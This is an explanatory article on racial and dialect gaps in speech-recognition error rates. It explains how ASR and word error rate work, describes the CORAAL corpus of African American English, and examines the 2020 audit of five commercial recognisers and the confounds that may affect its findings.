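# Accent and Dialect Gaps in Speech Recognition, and What the CORAAL Corpus of African American English Shows

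## How does speech recognition work, and how are its errors counted?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. Phone assistants, captioning tools and dictation programs use it, and it lets people who cannot easily type control a computer by voice. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) reports that five commercial systems made about 35 errors per hundred words when transcribing interviews with Black Americans, against 19 for white Americans. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of transcribed interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE).

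A difference like that could come from how people pronounce words, which words they use, or something about the recordings. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how a recogniser turns sound into words and how researchers count its mistakes.

### Accent and dialect

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. Everyone has both, including a newsreader from Ohio. The English of American schools and broadcasting, usually called mainstream US English, is one of many dialects, and it is the one most speech datasets contain.

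AAE is a dialect in this full sense, and many Black Americans use it to varying degrees. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes it as rule-governed. For instance, a speaker may leave out "is" in "she happy", but only where mainstream English would permit the contraction "she's". Some features of AAE are also found in other dialects, and many people who don't speak AAE sometimes drop the last consonant of "test".

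The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), by Jurafsky and Martin, says that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses a dialect that the training recordings contain. The difficulty depends on this match rather than on the dialect itself.

### From sound wave to text

Suppose someone says "she took the test" and drops the final consonant, so the last word sounds like "tes". Most recognisers first cut the sound wave into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measure each frame's energy in 80 or more frequency bands. A word in ordinary conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or 25 frames, so this four-word sentence becomes roughly a hundred columns of numbers, one per frame. The system then has to convert those numbers into words.

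A traditional recogniser does this with three parts, which its developers train or build separately. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) sets out the chain. An acoustic model maps the frames to phones, the individual sounds of speech. A pronunciation dictionary, compiled by hand, maps strings of phones to words. A language model then assigns probabilities to sequences of words; given "the dog jumped over the", to take an example from Koenecke and colleagues, it might put the chance that "fence" comes next at 5%. The recogniser searches for the word sequence with the best combined score:

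P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right is how well the sounds fit the words, which comes from the acoustic model and the dictionary. The second is how likely the words are before any sound is heard, which comes from the language model alone. In the example, the sounds fit the name "Tess" perfectly and the dictionary entry for "test" less well. But "she took the test" is a far more likely sentence than "she took the Tess", so a good language model can make up for the missing consonant. A developer could also fix the mismatch in the dictionary by listing "tes" as a second pronunciation of "test". Mojarad and Tang did this for many such words in the software they used to align CORAAL's recordings with their transcripts.

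An end-to-end system replaces the chain with a single neural network that learns from recordings paired with transcripts. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) lists removing the dictionary as an advantage, since dictionaries contain mistakes and many languages lack one. The network must then also learn spelling, which is awkward in English because some letters, such as the "k" in "knife", are silent.

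Two well-known end-to-end systems treat expectations about words very differently. The first is wav2vec 2.0, from Facebook AI. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) first trained it on recordings without transcripts. They masked stretches of the audio and had the network pick the right match for each from a set of decoys. They then fine-tuned it to output letters by training it further on a smaller set of transcribed speech. The network outputs a letter or a blank about every 20 milliseconds. A fixed rule merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so "tt_e_ss_t" becomes "test".

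This method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), makes the strong assumption that, given the audio, the letter at one step does not depend on the letters at any other step. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a CTC system therefore learns no language model of its own. It spells words as they sound, so without a separate language model wav2vec 2.0 produced "feeby" for "phoebe" and "wil" for "will". When Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned it on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, adding a language model cut the error rate on clearly recorded audiobooks from 38.3% to 4.6%. On its own, a CTC system might well transcribe the example as "she took the tes". It still uses some context, because the network processes the surrounding audio together with each frame.

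OpenAI's Whisper is the other. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. An encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into an internal representation, and a decoder outputs the text piece by piece. The probability of each piece depends on the sound and on the text so far:

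P(text | sound) = the product, over every piece i, of P(piece i | earlier pieces, sound)

Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and they trained it on preceding text in the hope that it would use this context to resolve unclear audio. After "she took the", the word "test" is likely even if the microphone didn't pick up its last consonant. The same mechanism can produce words that the audio doesn't support. Early Whisper models tended to insert plausible but almost always incorrect names for the speakers, because so many transcripts in the training data included speakers' names. The developers removed this behavior with further training. They couldn't fix it by correcting a dictionary entry, because a network of this kind encodes both sounds and word sequences in the same learned weights.

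More recent systems decode speech with a large language model (LLM) already trained on huge quantities of text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), by Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, describes the public ranking of the same name. On 27 March 2026, six of the ranking's ten most accurate systems for short English recordings used an LLM in this way. One of the six, Canary-Qwen, joins a speech encoder to an LLM called Qwen3-1.7B, according to *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026).

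A small network called a projector connects the encoder to the LLM. The encoder's output is much longer than the eventual text and is not in a form the LLM can use. In *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026), the projector shortens this output and converts it into the kind of vectors the LLM uses to represent text. The LLM then generates the transcript one piece at a time, much as Whisper's decoder does. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) examines a popular approach in which developers train only the projector and leave the LLM unchanged.

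Whisper's decoder learned which words to expect from transcripts of speech. An LLM learned this from text that may never have been spoken, most of it in standard English. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) starts from a concern about this difference. Strong expectations should help with "tes", but they could cause errors with "she happy" if the LLM's expectation of "she is happy" outweighs what the speaker said. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens often.

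Researchers can measure such expectations without any audio. Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and lower means more predictable. For a text of N words it is:

perplexity = exp( −(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ log P(word i | all earlier words) )

where the sum runs from the second word to the last. A model that gave every next word a probability of one in fifty would have a perplexity of 50, so the figure reads roughly as the number of reasonable continuations at each point. Koenecke and colleagues applied it to a phrase from one of their interviews. Under the language model GPT-2, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305 and "he's a pastor" one of 67.

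### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript, which a human has made from the same recording. The standard score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words and I the number of inserted words. N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Scoring software first lines the two texts up so that the total number of changes is as small as possible. Here is an invented case with one error of each kind:

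| Reference | my | sister | is | taking | the | early | bus | to | work | – | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | my | sister | – | taking | the | early | boss | to | work | for | today |
| Error | | | deletion | | | | substitution | | | insertion | |

The reference has ten words, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%.

WER can exceed 100%, because insertions add to the top of the fraction but not the bottom. If a speaker says "yes" and the system outputs "yes I did", the WER is 2 / 1, or 200%. A WER of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the words were right. Systems sometimes produce long runs of text that correspond to nothing in the audio, which are usually called hallucinations. Ginjala and colleagues report that one version of Whisper turned a sentence about an officer named Boyd into "the 1st day of the 1st day of", over and over. A few bad cases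 like this can raise a group's average WER considerably.

WER also gives every word the same weight, so it is only a rough guide to how much damage the errors do. It counts one deletion whether a system drops "is" from the sentence about the bus, which a reader would still understand, or "not" from "I did not sign it", which reverses the meaning. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers broadly agree a measure should give more weight to a word like "Tuesday" than to one like "of", but have not found a weighting that suits every use.

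An error rate also means little unless we know what kind of speech it was measured on. Jurafsky and Martin give rough error rates for good systems from 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A comparison between two groups of speakers has to hold such conditions steady, so that their effects aren't mistaken for differences between the groups.

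### Text normalisation

Before counting errors, researchers standardise both texts with a set of rules, a step called text normalisation. Otherwise, "OK" in one text and "okay" in the other would count as an error. Typical rules remove punctuation and fillers such as "um", convert capitals to lower case, put numbers into one format, and treat "I'm" and "I am" as the same. Radford and colleagues found that normalisation cut WER by up to half on several datasets, usually because the reference transcripts had a quirk such as a space inside contractions. They also warned that their results might favour Whisper, because they developed the rules by inspecting Whisper's output.

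No set of normalisation rules catches every difference in spelling. "Sara" and "Sarah", for example, sound the same. *ETC-Bench* (Qian, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing tools could convert pairs of sentences that sound the same but are written differently into a single form without damaging the meaning. Whisper's English normaliser, the best of the conventional tools on English, succeeded for 41% of the English pairs. Some of the errors counted in WER are therefore differences in spelling convention, and two studies that normalise differently can report different rates for the same output.

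Some AAE speakers pronounce "ask" as "aks", and some human transcribers write it that way. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in the reference transcripts because no recogniser outputs "aks", so a system that had recognised the word correctly would otherwise have been marked wrong. They also changed "gonna" to "going to" and removed swear words, which the five systems handled inconsistently. These rules are sensible, but a rule that applies mostly to words one group uses will mainly change that group's error rate.

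### Absolute and relative gaps

When two groups' error rates can be compared, there are two ways to state the difference. The absolute gap is one rate minus the other, in percentage points, and the relative gap is one rate divided by the other. Koenecke and colleagues found error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The absolute gap is therefore 16 percentage points, or 16 more errors per hundred words for Black speakers. The relative gap is about 1.8, meaning Black speakers had nearly twice as many errors per hundred words. The two gaps can move in opposite directions when a system improves.

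## What is CORAAL, and what speech does it contain?

Koenecke and colleagues found the 35% error rate for Black speakers using interviews from CORAAL. How far that rate applies to other Black Americans, or to other kinds of speech, depends on who the speakers were and how they were interviewed.

### African American English

AAE developed among enslaved Africans and their descendants, who were in contact with British dialects of English, African languages and, in some cases, creoles (new languages formed through contact between others). Linguists also call it African American Vernacular English or, increasingly, African American Language, which is the "AAL" in CORAAL. Its speakers share many features of pronunciation and grammar wherever they live.

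One pronunciation feature is consonant cluster reduction, in which speakers drop a final consonant, as in "tes" for "test". According to Mojarad and Tang, speakers drop the consonant more often before another consonant than before a vowel, and more often in a word like "wind" than in "guessed", where the final sound marks the past tense. In r-vocalisation, an "r" after a vowel turns into a vowel or disappears, so "door" can sound like "doe". In th-stopping, "d" or "t" replaces "th", as in "dis" for "this".

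The grammar differs as well. Speakers can leave out "is" or "are," as in "she happy," which is called a null copula. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "he be walking to school" means that he usually walks to school. Someone who knows only mainstream English might take it as a slip for "he is walking to school" and miss that it describes a habit. Completive "done" marks a finished action, so "she done left" means roughly that she has already gone.

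Speakers don't use these features in every sentence. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), a linguist marked five grammatical features in 100 CORAAL excerpts, each five conversational turns long. The null copula appeared in 32 of the 500 turns and habitual "be" in 14, and 37 of the excerpts had none of the five features. Much of CORAAL therefore looks like mainstream English when transcribed, even where it sounds different.

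AAE also varies by place, age and social class. The *CORAAL User Guide* (Kendall and Farrington, 2018) lists "jai", which means "very" in Washington, and "'bacca", for tobacco, in Princeville, North Carolina. In a study introduced in *New Perspectives on African American Language through Public Corpora* (Kendall, 2019), Jon Forrest and Walt Wolfram found that the choice between the pronunciations "-ing" and "-in" followed different patterns in Washington in the 1960s and the 2010s. An error rate for "AAE" is an average over this variety, so it depends on which speakers are in the sample.

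### How the corpus came about

Kendall and Farrington note that by the 1990s, sociolinguists had published over five times as many studies of AAE as of any other American dialect. Yet almost all the recordings behind that research were in private collections, often because the speakers had never agreed to wider sharing. In *CORAAL Is Only the Beginning*, Lanehart (2019) recalls contacting leading scholars about an open-access database more than twenty years earlier, but the effort led to nothing.

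Tyler Kendall and Charlie Farrington, linguists at the University of Oregon, edited CORAAL, the Corpus of Regional African American Language. Their team began work in 2015 with funding from the US National Science Foundation and released the first version in January 2018. They designed it to let researchers test competing theories on the same recordings and to give access to teachers and students who had no fieldwork of their own, not to test speech recognisers.

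The first release covered only Washington, combining interviews that the linguist Ralph Fasold's team recorded in 1968 and 1969 with new ones from the 2010s. Princeville and Rochester were added later in 2018, Atlanta by May 2020, the Lower East Side of New York and Valdosta by July 2021, and Detroit in June 2023. *CORAAL* (Kendall and Farrington, 2023), the corpus's download page, lists the June 2023 release, version 2023.06, as the current one, and De Timmerman and colleagues were still using it in January 2026. Mojarad and Tang count 222 primary speakers, 271 audio files and about 159.5 hours of speech in its eight components.

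The transcripts also change between versions. The October 2018 release changed every previously published transcript, mostly to fix typing errors and inconsistencies. Two studies that report results "on CORAAL" may therefore have used different speakers and slightly different reference transcripts.

### The interviews

A sociolinguistic interview is a long, loosely structured conversation that linguists use to get people talking much as they normally would. In Washington in 1968, the topics included games, school and favourite films. In Princeville, people talked about Hurricane Floyd, which flooded much of the town in 1999. CORAAL contains only the conversation, without the word lists and reading passages that some interviewers also recorded.

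The table draws on the component descriptions from ORAAL (Online Resources for African American Language), the Oregon project that publishes the corpus. Most of the entries for recording medium come from the User Guide and *Considering Performance in the Automated and Manual Coding of Sociolinguistic Variables*. A dash means that the component's description doesn't give the original medium.

| Place | Recorded | Primary speakers | Original medium |
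|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit, Michigan | 1966 | 40 | Analogue, digitised in 2019 |
| Washington, DC | 1968–1969 | 68 | Reel-to-reel tape |
| Princeville, North Carolina | 2003–2004 | 16 | Cassette tape |
| Lower East Side, New York City | 2008–2009 | 10 | – |
| Washington, DC | 2015–2017 | 48 | Digital |
| Rochester, New York | 2016–2017 | 14 | Digital |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 2017–2018 | 13 | – |
| Valdosta, Georgia | 2017–2019 | 12 | – |

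These counts add up to 221 speakers, one fewer than Mojarad and Tang's total. The Washington components contain more than half the speakers, and nearly half of all speakers were interviewed in the 1960s. Of the 68 people in the older Washington component, 38 are in the youngest age group, 19 and under, because Fasold's project concentrated on young people. No component comes from west of Atlanta, so the corpus leaves out California and the Mississippi Delta. The place names are only a rough guide to regional speech, since many of the Atlanta speakers grew up elsewhere.

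An average over the whole corpus therefore gives a lot of weight to Washington and to speech from sixty years ago. It also mixes tape recordings with modern digital ones, and recording equipment may affect error rates by itself.

### What the transcripts record

A student assistant typed each transcript, a graduate student in linguistics corrected the transcript while listening to the whole recording, and a final round removed private information and remaining inconsistencies. The main rule was to keep the speaker's grammar but use standard spelling, however the words were pronounced. If someone said "we was walkin", the transcript has "we was walking".

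Each line of a transcript gives a speaker code, the words, and their start and end times. In one line, just under a second long, a girl in Washington comparing children's games says "They almost alike". Her code, DCA_se1_ag1_f_02, identifies her as the second female speaker in the lowest of three social class groups and the youngest age group, in the older Washington component. Her sentence continues on the next line because she paused, and transcribers started a new line at any pause of about 60 to 70 milliseconds.

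The line preserves the null copula because the transcriber didn't add "are". A little later she says "she call your name", and the transcript doesn't add the "-s" either. But the spelling "almost" doesn't show whether she pronounced the final "t". Someone has to check the audio, and even then the answer is often unclear. When two people coded 2,714 words of this kind for Mojarad and Tang, they agreed on only 60%. Alignment software agreed with one coder on 64% of the words and with the other on 41%.

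Sometimes a missing sound could be due to either pronunciation or grammar. If a speaker says "the boy name Bill", she may have dropped the last consonant of "named", or she may have used a verb form with no ending. The rules required transcribers to write "named" in such cases. As a result, the transcripts probably show fewer unmarked verbs than speakers used, and a count of AAE features based on the text alone will be somewhat low.

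The rule on standard spelling has exceptions. Transcribers wrote "gonna", "tryna" (trying to), "finna" (fixing to, or about to) and "aks" (ask) when they heard them, but they always wrote "used to" in full. They kept fillers such as "um", and marked restarts with a hyphen, as in "That was- that was some good times." They put laughter and other noises in angle brackets. Names and addresses were replaced with codes in the text and tones in the audio. Text normalisation has to handle all of these before anyone scores a recogniser against the transcripts.

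Other professionals would have transcribed the same speech differently. Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024), in *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, obtained three commercial transcripts of about ten hours of CORAAL and compared them with each other and with the original. When they scored one human transcript against another, the WER was between 10% and 20%. The transcription company Rev, which produced two of the three, tells its staff to follow English grammar conventions while preserving "the integrity of what was spoken", so a transcriber has to guess whether to write "she call" or "she calls". CORAAL's rule specifies which to write, which is an advantage for studying how recognisers handle AAE grammar.

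### Limits as a test of speech recognition

The interviews in CORAAL are long conversations between two people, while a voice command is a few words to a machine, which the user may speak more carefully than usual. Results on CORAAL are therefore a better guide to how well software would transcribe an oral history or a long meeting than to how well a phone would recognize a request to set a timer.

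Speakers may also shift towards more standard forms when the interviewer is a stranger or is not African American. De Timmerman and colleagues therefore restricted their sample to interviews in which an African American interviewer had a close relationship with the speaker. Only 48 interviews qualified, from Washington, Valdosta, Atlanta and Rochester. In Valdosta, most of the speakers already knew their interviewer, Minnie Quartey.

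If people held back AAE features in the other interviews, CORAAL understates how different their speech would be among friends, and possibly how many errors a recogniser would make on it. A difference in error rates between places in the corpus, such as Princeville and Valdosta, could reflect regional speech or how well people knew their interviewers. Grammar can also vary with topic, which Jessica Grieser studied using the 1968 Washington interviews.

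CORAAL also has no white comparison group. To measure a racial gap, researchers need white speakers from another collection, as Koenecke and colleagues did, and that collection has its own interviewers, topics and microphones. A difference between the two sources of data can then be mistaken for a difference between the two groups of people. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) call this problem "confounding by provenance" in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*.

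A better match was possible for at least Detroit, where the original survey covered more than 700 white and Black residents, but CORAAL took only Black speakers from it. ORAAL has separately published a partial substitute for read speech. In these recordings, 45 of the newer Washington speakers read a short passage that people with many other accents have also read for the online Speech Accent Archive. Comparing the two sets holds the words constant but not the recording conditions, and speakers reading a set text can't use AAE grammar of their own.

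Some recognisers may have been trained on the CORAAL interviews. The corpus is free to download under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-SA 4.0), so anyone may copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and release adapted versions under the same terms. Companies must ask permission to use it commercially, and additional licences exist for the newer Washington component and for Atlanta, Princeville and Valdosta.

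Researchers use CORAAL as training material. *GC-LoRA* (2026), which describes a method for adapting recognisers to new kinds of speech, used 133 hours of CORAAL for training and other portions for development and testing. It first discarded every utterance on which a version of Whisper had a word error rate above 50%. A filter like this removes faulty transcripts, but it can also remove the speech that recognisers transcribe worst, so error rates on the remaining speech may be too low to compare with those on the unfiltered corpus.

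A system trained on CORAAL's interviews should do better on them than on new AAE speakers, so the measured gap would be too small. Researchers can avoid this in their own experiments by keeping the test speakers out of the training data, but they can't check whether a commercial system trained on CORAAL if its developer keeps the training data private. No public evidence shows that any such system did, and the licence makes it less likely. But the audio and transcripts have been online since 2018, and developers such as OpenAI have collected recordings with transcripts from the internet on a very large scale.

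## What did the 2020 audit of five commercial systems find?

CORAAL's editors built it for linguists. In March 2020, Koenecke and colleagues, a team of engineers and linguists mostly at Stanford University, published an audit that used it to test the fairness of speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The team tested the systems from outside, sending recordings to each one and scoring the text that came back, without knowing how the system worked or what speech its developers had trained it on.

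The team ran its tests in late May and early June 2019, according to The New York Times, in *There Is a Racial Divide in Speech-Recognition Systems, Researchers Say* (2020). The results therefore describe systems of 2019, published in 2020, and not what the same companies sell today. They also describe tools for software developers rather than voice assistants. Four of the companies sold transcription as an online service, and the team built its own iOS app to reach Apple's free recogniser. The team couldn't establish whether Siri or Alexa ran on the same technology, because the companies don't disclose this, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret...*

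### Making the two groups comparable

The Black speakers came from CORAAL's interviews in Princeville, Rochester and Washington. The team used the newer Washington interviews, not those from the 1960s. The white speakers came from Voices of California, a collection of interviews that linguists are still recording across the state. The team chose the interviews from Sacramento, the state capital, and Humboldt County, a mostly white rural area in the north.

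From these 217 interviews, the team kept only adults with reasonably clean recordings and, in the California set, only non-Hispanic white speakers. It then extracted the longest stretches in which the interviewee spoke without interruption, starting and stopping at natural pauses. Each snippet lasted 5 to 50 seconds, since some systems couldn't process anything longer. Using uninterrupted speech made the test easier than a full interview, where people talk over each other.

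The human transcripts also needed cleaning, beyond the changes to words like "aks" and "gonna". Transcribers had flagged something as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of the Californian ones. The team deleted these flags because the systems usually skipped the same passages. If a system did produce words there, they would count as insertions, and this would happen more often with CORAAL. But when the team left out the questionable snippets altogether, the results were nearly identical. They also changed little without the snippets that contained hard-to-spell place names. (The systems regularly turned "Humboldt" into "humble".)

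At this point there were 4,445 snippets from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers. Age and gender affect error rates, so a difference between the groups in either could have created a gap or hidden one. To deal with this, the team used propensity-score matching. A statistical model estimated, for every snippet:

propensity score = P(speaker is Black | speaker's age, speaker's gender, snippet's length)

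Suppose a snippet from a 30-year-old man has a score of 0.6. This means the model estimates a 60% chance that he is Black, based only on his age, his gender and the snippet's length. If he is Black, the matching software looks for an unused snippet from a white speaker with almost exactly the same score, and drops his snippet if it can't find one. The two speakers in a pair may still differ in age, because different combinations of age, gender and length can produce the same score. Over thousands of pairs, though, the two groups have very similar mixtures of all three.

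Matching discarded more than half of the material, leaving 2,141 snippets in each group, or 19.8 hours in total, from 73 Black speakers and 42 white speakers. The average snippet lasted 17 seconds, the average age was 45, and men spoke in 44% of the snippets. Matching balances only the variables used in the score, so the two groups still differed in region and in who had recorded them.

### Error rates by system, snippet and gender

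Error rates averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers but differed widely between systems. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%. Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%, possibly because it produced text in real time while the others appeared to process each snippet as a whole. The accuracy figures in NBC DFW's *A Start-Up Says Its Voice Recognition Tech Beats Google and Amazon* imply error rates for Black speakers of about 31% for Amazon and Google and about 38% for IBM.

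The ratio of the error rate for Black speakers to that for white speakers was similar at both ends of the range, about 1.8 for Microsoft and 2.0 for Apple. The absolute gap was 12 percentage points for Microsoft and 22 for Apple. Microsoft's system, the better of the two, made many fewer errors on Black speakers than Apple's did, but still more than Apple's made on white speakers.

Average error rates are also a poor guide to how often a transcript is unusable. Koenecke and colleagues averaged the five systems' error rates on each snippet and counted the snippets above 50%, a level at which they considered a transcript unusable. The share was 23% for Black speakers and 1.6% for white speakers, a ratio of about 14 to 1. The cut-off is a judgement, and a different one would give a different ratio. But the result shows that the extra errors were concentrated enough that nearly a quarter of the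 Black speakers' snippets would have needed typing out again.

The gap was also wider among men:

| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black speakers | 41% | 30% | 11 points |
| White speakers | 21% | 17% | 4 points |

Earlier research had found that recognisers do somewhat worse on men in conversation, probably because men speak more informally, shorten more of their words and stumble more often. That could explain the four-point difference among white speakers, but it does not explain why the difference among Black speakers is nearly three times as large. The matching had made Black and white speakers comparable but had not done the same for men and women, so the team also fitted regression models that adjusted for age and snippet length. In these models, the gender difference was again much larger among Black speakers than among white speakers.

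The standard errors on all these rates are at most 0.6 percentage points, about what one would expect from treating every snippet as an independent observation. But the snippets come from 115 people, and snippets from the same person tend to be alike, so the uncertainty about Black and white speakers in general is larger. Even so, a gap of 16 points in the same direction on all five systems is very unlikely to be an accident of who was in the sample.

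### Dialect density

Error rates for Black speakers varied widely by location. The median snippet had an error rate of 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington, but only 20% in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18%. To find out why Rochester was different, the team measured how much AAE the speakers used.

A linguist familiar with AAE listened to 150 randomly chosen snippets, 50 from each CORAAL site, and noted every AAE feature in them. Dialect density is the number of these features divided by the number of words:

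dialect density = (pronunciation features + grammatical features) / words

The article's worked example is from Princeville: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." The linguist found five dialect features in it.

| Word | Feature | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| at | Final consonant dropped | Pronunciation |
| that | "d" in place of "th" | Pronunciation |
| Enterprise | "r" after a vowel weakened or dropped | Pronunciation |
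| done | Completive "done" | Grammar |
| name | No plural "-s" | Grammar |

The sentence has 13 words, so its density is 5 / 13, or 0.38. Every feature counts the same, whether it is a slightly weakened "r" or a verb construction that mainstream US English doesn't have.

The example is far denser than most of the speech in the sample. A typical snippet ran to 47 words and contained 3.5 pronunciation features but only 0.5 grammatical ones. The average density was 0.11, and it differed sharply between the three sites:

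| Site | Speakers | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington | 39 | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 | 18% | – |
| Humboldt County | 25 | 15% | – |

Princeville averaged roughly one feature in every five words, and Rochester one in every 21. The sites rank in the same order by density as by error rate. Error rates also tended to rise with density across the 150 individual snippets, a trend the article shows with a regression line rather than a correlation coefficient.

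In Rochester, Black speakers who used few AAE features had error rates near those of white Californians. If the systems had simply done badly on Black people's voices, these speakers should have had error rates about as high as those of the other CORAAL speakers. Koenecke and colleagues caution that with only 13 speakers in Rochester, they can't tell whether Black residents of the city generally speak this way or whether these particular people happened to. Princeville, at the other extreme, was also the only site recorded on cassette tape.

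The density measure has limits. Two other sociolinguists each recoded ten snippets, and their densities correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74. The coders largely agreed on which snippets were dense, but they may not have heard the same features in the same words. Since seven out of eight features were matters of pronunciation, a link between density and errors can't by itself separate the effects of pronunciation and grammar. To separate them, the team ran further tests on vocabulary, perplexity and identical phrases, and concluded that pronunciation was mainly responsible.

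Density may also help explain the gender difference. It averaged 0.13 in the men's snippets and 0.096 in the women's, which fits the men's higher error rate. But this difference in density is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

### How the companies and the field responded

The New York Times reported that when the results came out, Apple and Microsoft declined to comment, IBM didn't reply, and Amazon pointed to a web page about its continual improvements. A Google spokesman said the company had been working on variations in speech for several years. Google researchers had already published a paper on bias in an older kind of recogniser in 2014.

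HKS Spotlight's *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition Systems* counts 44 stories about the audit in 36 outlets. Some of this coverage treated the 35% error rate as the share of words that the systems got wrong, although the rate also counts words that the systems inserted.

Microsoft (2022) gave the fullest public response in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*. The company acknowledged that its testing before release hadn't adequately accounted for differences in how people speak. It had since brought in a sociolinguist and tried to collect more varied speech, but had struggled to work out how to do so respectfully. The post gives no new error rates for Black speakers. The company's *Speech-to-text fairness information* page describes an assessment by age and gender only, although it acknowledges that accuracy can also vary with race, ethnicity and region.

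Amazon has published figures, but they are difficult to set beside the audit's. AWS's *Amazon Transcribe* (2024), a description of the service by Amazon's cloud computing division, covers the version current in November 2023. On one dataset of natural speech, with 65 groups defined by age, ancestry, gender and regional dialect, accuracy was at least 92% for every group. The measure is F1, which combines the share of output words that are correct with the share of spoken words that the system recovered. In terms of the errors that make up WER:

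F1 = 2H / (2H + 2S + D + I)

where H is the number of correctly transcribed words. An F1 of 92% can correspond to a WER of anywhere from 8%, if all the errors are substitutions, to about 17%, if they are all insertions. Either would be far below the 31% that Amazon's system had on CORAAL in 2019. But the document doesn't name the dataset or mention AAE, so the improvement could come from a better system, from easier recordings or from both.

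Speechmatics, a smaller competitor in Cambridge, England, used the audit's data and announced an accuracy of 82.8% for African American voices, compared with 68.6% for Google and Amazon (WERs of 17.2% and 31.4%). The Google and Amazon figures came from the 2020 article, so Speechmatics was comparing its new system with its rivals' old ones. A lower error rate for Black speakers also doesn't show that the gap has narrowed unless we know the rate for white speakers.

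Before the audit, Microsoft warned investors in its August 2018 annual report that datasets might "contain biased information", though the passage was about AI in general. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) quotes this warning in a study of filings to the US financial regulator by companies that provide or use AI. At the end of 2022, no more than 5% of those companies disclosed discrimination by AI as a risk.

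Researchers soon built on the audit, and some wanted more than error rates. Zion Mengesha, who co-wrote it, went on to study how recognition errors affect African American users, in work with Google (Mengesha, Sublewski and Tuennerman, 2021). Martin and Wright (2023), in *Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, argue that research on racial bias in recognisers makes too little use of what linguists know about AAE. That criticism applies less to the audit than to much of the later research, since John Rickford, a specialist in African American speech, was one of the audit's authors. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, by Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, reviews 44 papers, only two of them from linguistics. It calls audits of this kind important but insufficient, because they leave out who decides how a system is built and what counts as fair.

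Koenecke suggested in Scientific American that companies treat the study as a preliminary benchmark and keep testing against it, and the paper itself recommended that developers regularly publish their progress. Few have done so regularly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reviewed the technical reports behind 16 prominent models released between 2021 and 2025. They counted 61 evaluations on English speech, of which only 12 took a range of accents into account, while every developer tested on mainstream US English.

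## Could recording quality, region or transcription explain the gap?

The Black and white speakers in the 2020 audit came from different research projects on opposite sides of the country. If recognisers do worse on one project's recordings, or if one project's way of transcribing raises the error count, the audit could show a racial gap that has little to do with how people speak.

### Recording quality

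Cassette tape adds hiss and loses some of the high frequencies that distinguish sounds such as "s" and "f". Princeville was the only site in the audit with interviews on cassette, and it also had the highest error rate. To find out whether the tape was responsible, Li and colleagues ran Whisper large-v2, one of the larger versions of OpenAI's recogniser, on CORAAL's 2021 release. The error rates for whole interviews, including the interviewer's speech, were:

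| Site | Original recording | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Princeville | Cassette tape | 33.2% |
| Lower East Side | Digital, no microphone for the interviewee | 26.6% |
| Washington, 1968–1969 | Reel-to-reel tape | 22.1% |
| Atlanta | Digital | 21.1% |
| Washington, 2015–2017 | Digital | 19.8% |
| Valdosta | Digital | 19.1% |
| Rochester | Digital | 13.7% |

(The article lists these scores out of order in one place. The table follows a later sentence that gives Princeville 33.16% and the Lower East Side 26.55%, which leaves 13.67% for Rochester.)

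The three highest error rates come from the two taped sites and the one digital site where interviewees did not have their own microphones, as we would expect if poor sound causes errors.

Li and colleagues then cut the interviews into single utterances and kept only the interviewees' speech. Error rates rose, perhaps because Whisper had less context, and Princeville's rose the most, to 56%. The Georgia cities of Atlanta and Valdosta had error rates between 25% and 27%. Princeville's rate was surprising because it was twice as high, even though Georgia and North Carolina are close in geography and history.

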